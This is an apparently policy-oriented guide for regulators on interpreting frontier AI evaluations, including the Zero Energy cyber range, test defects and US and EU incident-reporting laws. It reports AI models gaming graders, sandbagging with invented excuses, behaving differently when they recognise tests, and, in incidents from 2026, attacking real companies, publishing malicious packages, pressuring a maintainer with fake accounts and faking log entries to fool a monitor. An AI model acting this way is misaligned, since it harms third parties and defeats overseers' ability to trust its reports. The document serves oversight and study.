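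Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify their assumptions about misuse by people. Testers can work with experts who understand likely attackers, and can use advantages the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, because they know of no way to justify the assumption that testers have found the true limit of the model's abilities. Testers need to find that limit because the model might use methods that no human attacker would consider.

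Forecasts about the next model need further assumptions. A developer may plan to watch for an early-warning ability and stop when it appears. This works only if the warning ability appears before the dangerous one, with enough training in between for testers to notice it. It also requires reasonably accurate forecasts, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no track record of these in 2024. AISI's later experience supports their doubt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026.

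Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers list these assumptions and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would publish them unless doing so would be dangerous, for example by alerting attackers to a new method. Regulators could halt development if tests revealed unacceptable danger or the developer failed to justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want reviewers to be satisfied that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

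The list of assumptions in this proposal would take little work to produce and would make system cards much easier to check. A developer might fill it with standard phrases, which is a good reason to have outside reviewers. The proposed halt is far more demanding. According to the proposal, developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would stop a great deal of frontier development at once, which some people would welcome. A government that does not want to go so far can still require the list and reject any safety claim that depends on an assumption the developer cannot defend.

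Even a full list would leave room for judgement. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and explained in its August 2026 risk report that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. No formula converts such incidents into a rating. Officials reading such a rating can usefully ask what evidence would have changed it.

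### Why finding an ability is stronger evidence than not finding it

One genuine success is enough to establish that a model can do a task under the test conditions. A failure has many possible explanations besides a lack of ability. The testers may have made too few attempts, set too small a budget or left out a necessary tool, or the model may have recognised the test or deliberately held back, so better testing can overturn a finding that a model lacks an ability.

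In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the office part of the network. The newer checkpoint then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the April version could have done it, but an official who had recorded that spring that the model could not attack industrial systems would soon have had to revise that conclusion.

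The same asymmetry applies to safeguards. One working jailbreak shows that someone can get past a model's protections, but an unsuccessful search shows only that these testers found no way past them in the time they had.

Developers' wording often reflects the difference between failing to rule out an ability and claiming that a model has it. In August, OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, meaning it lacked convincing evidence of safety. In September, OpenAI stated that Astra did meet the threshold, which is a claim about ability that needs positive evidence.

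A regulator should expect more detail from a developer who reports that a model is safe than from one who reports that it is dangerous. A short account of one well-checked case in which the model completed a dangerous task may be enough to justify precautions. A report that the model failed needs to include the number of attempts, the budget, the tools and the reasons the testers gave up. How much evidence a release decision needs also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

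When a model succeeds at a task, the testers have to rule out cheating and remembered answers. Even a genuine success in a simulation is several steps away from harm.

### Reading UK AISI's Zero Energy report

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* with a technical report. Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range the institute has built. The result quickly became a headline about a model that broke into a company network in five hours, so it is a good example to read in order.

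*Version.* AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It also tested GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All three ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure ability, but the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity work.

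*Tasks.* The evaluation had one task, on one simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but did not plant one in this range.

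A mistake in the router's settings made the network easier to attack than intended. It let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in through the outer ones. AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the newest security updates. Automatic defences were running, but nobody was watching for intruders.

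*Effort.* AISI gave the models only the objective and did not allow internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. AISI said that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and that readers should treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling". The two Astra models succeeded anyway, but they may be able to do more than the results show. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failure doesn't establish that it can't succeed, since AISI acknowledged that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

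*Baseline.* The comparison is with other models. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Thesis9 points out that the five months some coverage compared with that run is the time AISI spent building the test, not passing it. A human baseline would require skilled attackers to try the same network. AISI also could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

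*Uncertainty.* GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, its success rate on this range is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth, which gives a lower bound of about 76%. These results do not show that the newer model is more reliable, though it was much faster and cheaper. They also do not show how either model would do on other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

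*Risk claim.* AISI concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, and that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The results most closely match the part of that rating about devising a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a broad goal. The other part, about attacks on *many* well-protected systems, needs evidence from more than one network.

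The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, applied the results to real company networks in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency's view that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that do not meet official security standards. The agency added that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. This careful claim depends on what the NCSC knows about British companies' defences, which the range did not measure.

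The report is therefore strong evidence that these models, without safeguards, can take over a small and fairly well-secured Windows network on their own once they have a way in. It does not cover whether they could avoid detection, stay in the network or do damage there. Nor does it cover cloud systems, which most organisations now use, or how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI plans to test break-ins from outside separately from attacks that start inside, which would remove the doubt that the router mistake created.

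### Questions to put to a developer

- Which version of the model produced each result, with which safeguards on, and how does it differ from the version that customers or your own staff will use?
- Did you run this test on other versions or with other settings and leave out the results?
- How many tasks were there, how many independent attempts did the model make at each, which runs did you discard, and what is the interval around the score?
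- What budget, tools and extra training did the model have, and was it still improving when you stopped?
- Who were the people in the human baseline, and did they have the same time and tools?
- Who read the records of the runs to check that the successes and failures were genuine?
- Which assumptions connect this score to your claim about harm, and which of them can you not defend?
- What result would have led you to the opposite conclusion?

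## Why a test result can mislead

More attempts at a test reduce the effect of luck but don't correct faults in the test itself. Some faults make a model look weaker than it is, some make it look stronger, and some change how it behaves. An official who knows the likely direction of the error can often still use the result.

### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Testers may set too small a budget, leave out a tool, or write prompts that suit a different model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested several models on one skill with the same 20 questions. Questions that worked well for one model could leave another performing little better than chance, so using one fixed set would have ranked the models partly by how well the wording suited them. They instead used a fifth of the data to choose the best questions for each model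 and checked the choice on the rest.

Signs of weak elicitation include a score that is still rising when the budget runs out, a much better result from another team, and many failures with trivial causes, such as a broken tool. Testers can raise the budget until the score levels off, repair the tools and tune the prompts to each model, but they often need the developer's help. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software (METR, 2026).

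### Leaked questions and shortcuts

Developers collect training data so widely that it may include a test's questions and answers. A model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 40% of unfamiliar tasks but has memorized the answers to 30 of the 100 tasks in a test. It will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70, so the testers will report a score of about 58%.

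Testers have reason to suspect a leak when the model does much worse on new tasks of the same difficulty, or gives correct answers without any working. The best remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private. OpenAI's set of more recent browser flaws served a similar purpose, and Astra also did well on it.

A model can inflate its score by cheating. In one of METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and the model's score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. Counting those runs as successes overstates the model's skill, but counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might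 have solved some of the tasks without cheating. A regulator can ask for the score under both rules, and should distrust any conclusion that holds under only one.

### Worn-out tests

When several strong models score close to 100%, the test no longer shows which is stronger or how quickly they are improving. This can happen fast in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges. By the time it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had added harder tests, including ExploitBench. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench less than three months later.

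Testers can add harder tasks before models reach the maximum score, or they can measure something other than success, such as time and cost, which distinguished the two Astra models on Zero Energy.

A test can be equally uninformative when every model scores zero. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of the eight production models it tested carried it out. The simulation might have been unable to detect this behavior in any model, so Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. This version attacked in 38% of runs. A regulator can ask for the same check whenever a developer reports that a model never misbehaved.

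### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness matters most when a model that recognises a test then behaves differently. Researchers have measured the recognition more thoroughly than its effect.

Some of the evidence that models recognise tests comes from the reasoning they write while they work. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, a private evaluator, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training. These figures are lower bounds on how often the models recognised a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it.

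Li and colleagues avoided that problem by asking models directly. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark. Each model's score for a record was the share of its answers that classified the record as a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, roughly the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test record than to a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had a higher AUROC than that company's older models.

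These numbers measure how well models recognise tests when asked, and models may notice less on their own. The records of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble a developer's ordinary traffic. The method is also sensitive to details such as which model had written a real-use record, which accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. But the models in the study are older than today's best, and the trend within each company suggests that current models recognise tests at least as well.

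The evidence about behaviour is more mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. They compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

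The finding suits developers because it implies that alarming test results overstate the danger, so a regulator should want to see how OpenAI chose the "comparable" cases. The finding also may not hold for newer models. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

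peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at the test's purpose, so the result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that purpose matters more than the mere fact of a test. But it is a warning about honeypots. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the runs in most of peralice's honeypot environments, yet it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming test. Astra's perfect record on OpenAI's honeypot deserves similar caution.

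Developers do not always report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for this awareness. In 43% of the audit records, the tools connected the awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the audit's findings upwards or downwards.

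Testers can estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without signs of a test and reporting both results. They can also build tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and letting the new model write its own. This makes a test more realistic, but some clues remain. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected whether the test was recognised, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. Testers with access to a model's internals can also alter the signals linked to test awareness and see whether its behaviour changes.

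### Sandbagging

A model that sandbags a test fails on purpose, so its score understates its ability. Better prompts and a bigger budget may not help, because the model can still fail deliberately.

Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teun van der Weij and others, which found that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations. The study doesn't establish how often they do so without encouragement. Anthropic has published figures on a milder problem, in which a model recognises a constraint and then argues its way around it. Its classifiers flagged this in about 2% to 3% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes. In 18.6% of the flagged episodes, the model made up an excuse to give up. In one of Anthropic's examples, it called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. A model that does this in a test scores lower than it could, even if it isn't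 trying to hide its ability from the testers.

Sandbagging could also distort measurements of evaluation awareness, because a model that hid its awareness would look less aware than it was. Li and colleagues assume that models answer honestly when asked whether a record comes from a test, and acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers had checked this.

One warning sign is an odd pattern of results, such as a model solving hard tasks but failing easy ones that need the same skill. Testers can also train the model briefly on similar tasks, rewarding success. If its score rises more than such brief training could explain, it probably had the ability already. This method works only if the model cannot also hold back during the training, so a small improvement is weaker evidence than a large one.

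### Changes after testing

After a test, developers may retrain the model, change its instructions, connect it to the internet or loosen a safeguard. Any of these changes could make the test result too high or too low for the changed system.

Mythos 5's training shows how much a seemingly small change can matter. Anthropic trained one version with tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without those tasks and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. The company's tests found slightly worse conduct in the second version, but the difference was within the range it had seen between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

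Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake. It later built a test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, while a version trained with more of the tasks had a median of 2. An official who had seen only the earlier results would have had little reason to object to the release.

Developers should therefore repeat the most important tests when a model's version, instructions, tools or safeguards change. Retesting after every small update would be expensive, so a regulator could list the changes that require retesting, such as further training, new access to outside systems or a much larger computing budget.

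### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Testers find many of these problems by reading what a model did and the reasoning it wrote along the way, which is how METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. On December 2, 2026, UK AISI published evidence that this kind of oversight is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let overseers catch a model doing something undesirable. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

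In May, UK AISI described how it expected oversight to erode, drawing on [25 expert interviews](#). The December results come from its own tests of new models before release. A record of a model's reasoning that shows no problems is therefore less reassuring than it was a year ago. Regulators should expect testers to check a model's actions and their effects as well as its explanations.

### Four tests that reached real systems

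The danger discussed so far is that a model recognizes when it is being tested. Models can also treat real systems as part of a test, as they did in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic began a review of 141,006 test runs on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, which it made public on July 30. It found a fourth in August while collecting records for METR, and disclosed it on September 9 after a wider search of about 481 million records.

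All four happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, the private security laboratory. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but not which systems were off limits. The test machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products.

In this test of Claude Opus 4.7, the fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model failed to get what it needed from the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It obtained passwords and several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. In every run it recognised that the system was real but carried on. When Anthropic later replayed the run it had studied most closely, the model said in 89% of its answers that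 the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to attack. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which the model acted against the company from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish malicious software under that name on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It looked for money to pay for a phone number, eventually found an email provider that worked without one, and opened an account. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes these belonged to security companies checking new software. One system leaked login details, which the model used to enter the system owner's live database.

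Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which labelled 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way.

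In this test of an internal research model, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company as real. This was lucky, because when Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

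In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work because of another configuration error. After failing to reach the target in other ways, it broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed the settings and read one person's personal information. It tried to give up eight times in all.

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to a faulty test set-up and thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that reading because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. Its pre-release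 audits had given no warning of misconduct this serious.

Even so, the test conditions made that misconduct more likely. When Anthropic reran the task with an explicit option to quit without penalty after the target disappeared, the research model quit every time. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Testers can give the model a working option to quit and state clearly which systems are in scope.

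Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident, in tests where UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

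Both organisations then recreated such situations in simulations. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of Anthropic's 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. The newer models were less likely to decide that they were in a simulation, and acted harmfully less often even when they did, which supports Anthropic's view that training improved them. But this evidence relies on what the models wrote, which was also the weakness in Anthropic's July account. A regulator should not treat the whole drop from 82% to about 30% as a gain in safety.

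Researchers also disagree about how much a harmful act counts when the model says that the situation isn't real. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models did serious harm only after saying that their surroundings were fake, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model's reasons for calling its targets simulated were often invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. This rule is safer because a model that is willing to do harm whenever it believes it is in a simulation will sometimes mistake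 a real situation for a simulated one.

The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in any test, and the two that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the attacks. A government that runs such tests takes the same risk. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and says a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic has added monitors that stop a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

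### What a flawed test can still establish

Tests are useful even before these problems are fixed. UK AISI's tests were imperfect, but they found real weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. The UK government says developers use the institute's findings to strengthen those safeguards.

The reply is weaker when a developer wants to use a test to show that a model is safe. Anthropic's audits missed the conduct that its own cybersecurity tests then set off by accident. Which conclusions survive depends on the defect:

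| Defect | What an official can still conclude | What to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The model can do at least this much | The model can do no more |
| Leaked questions | Success on new, private tasks reflects skill | Success on the old questions reflects skill |
| Shortcuts | The model will break rules under these conditions | The score measures the intended skill |
| Worn-out test | The model can do nearly all of these tasks | Models with similar scores are equally able |
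| Evaluation awareness | The model did a harmful thing in this setting | The rate of good or bad conduct will be the same in real use |
| Sandbagging | Genuine successes show ability | Failures show a lack of ability |
| Later changes | The tested version performed this way | The current version will do the same |

A test can have several defects at once, and opposite errors do not reliably cancel out. If some questions have leaked and the testers also set a small budget, the score could be too high or too low, and an official has no way to calculate the net error. The official would learn more from a few new tasks run with a generous budget than from another hundred runs of the old test.

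## Requiring developers to report, and investigating incidents

A government can require developers to report their own test results and incidents even if it employs nobody who can test a model. This requires lawyers, investigators and a few people who can read a system card critically, but no laboratory. California already has such a law, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union combines a binding act with a voluntary code.

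### Who must report, when, and at what penalty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, is much closer to California's law. One remaining difference is that New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, according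 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act. Others, including Meta, which decided in 2025 not to sign, have to show compliance in some other way.

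| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
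| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. California's legislators cut that maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

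### Which gap each duty closes

Registration shows officials who is building frontier models. New York requires large developers to keep filings on their ownership and business up to date, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank. California has no such register. The EU registers models as well as companies. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. This notice can reach officials before the model is released, whereas a list of companies would not have revealed the unreleased models that worried staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

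A published safety framework lets officials see what a developer has promised. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous-capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the law sets no standard for the content. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

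A developer's legal obligations therefore depend on how it words its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated its framework in how it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group could make that claim because the framework was specific enough to check the launch against. A developer that promises only "appropriate" safeguards runs less legal risk, so regulators have good reason to set minimum content for frameworks.

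Release reports cover test results. When a large developer releases a frontier model in California, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. The EU code is more demanding. By the time a model goes on the market, signatories send the AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the risk acceptable.

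SB 53's release reports do not cover models that stay inside the company, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. For those models, large developers send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. This is one of the few legal requirements anywhere that give a government information about internal deployment, but Cal OES receives only the developer's own account of whatever assessments the developer decided to carry out.

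Incident reports should reveal failures, and here the definition matters more than the deadline. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
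3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first. The EU code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, which developers must report within five days. It also requires updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it.

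Whistleblower protection matters when a company does not report a problem itself. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

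These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect talking to journalists, which is how the public learned of staff fears about unreleased models. The Future of Privacy Forum found similar protections in Illinois's law, which also requires developers to commission outside audits. The Forum mentioned none in New York's law.

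### California's first year

In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues study how to put SB 53 into practice. They describe the law as a way to produce evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasoning behind it, and public bodies check what the companies say. They write that several hypothetical risks, such as models breaking into outside databases, became documented ones in the year after the law passed. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

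Although SB 53 is already in force, Singer and colleagues list many questions that California still has to settle, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They call the law a critical first step. Singer co-wrote the 2025 California report that first outlined the approach, so this is a sympathetic assessment.

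The "trust" half of the arrangement is more developed than the "verify" half. Developers and members of the public can report incidents through a working Cal OES portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to inspect a company or test a model. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted original for five years, but the act does not expressly entitle Cal OES to see that original.

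Outsiders cannot yet judge how well reporting works because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law and Cal OES will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it also prevents anyone outside government from knowing how many reports Cal OES has received, if any.

New York may find it easier than California to fix its rules. The Davis Wright Tremaine analysis describes broad powers for New York's Department of Financial Services to write regulations, but the only regulations SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES adopt are ones accepting federal reporting rules as a substitute. If California's definition of an incident proves too narrow, the legislature has to change it.

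### The Hugging Face break-in as a regulator would see it

An incident in July 2026 was a serious test of the definition. On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test, intending to keep them isolated from each other. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

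The public learned about this in stages, almost entirely from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI had invited. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions on its systems, as KQED reported. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the attacker was its own. A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on August 5. On August 26, it published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

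A regulator first has to decide whether the law requires a report. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to Mission Local. That is a reasonable reading of the first three categories, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, but the fourth is harder to judge. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable in California, New York or Illinois.

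Evidence on the fourth category came out only after Snow spoke. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check for cheating, not a person. A lawyer could argue that tampering with records subverts monitoring whatever the motive, or that cheating on a test shows no increase in catastrophic risk. Cal OES could have judged this better if it had been able to demand the records first.

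A faster deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI went public before any of the deadlines would have passed. It knew about the attack by July 21 at the latest. Counting from that day, it would have had until July 24 to report under New York's rule, July 26 under the EU code's rule for cybersecurity breaches and August 5 under California's rule. The EU code's category fits the attack better than any of California's. But about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market.

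Even a timely California report might have contained very little information. The form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. In the first week, an investigator would need to know much more, starting with whether the incident was over. In this case, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

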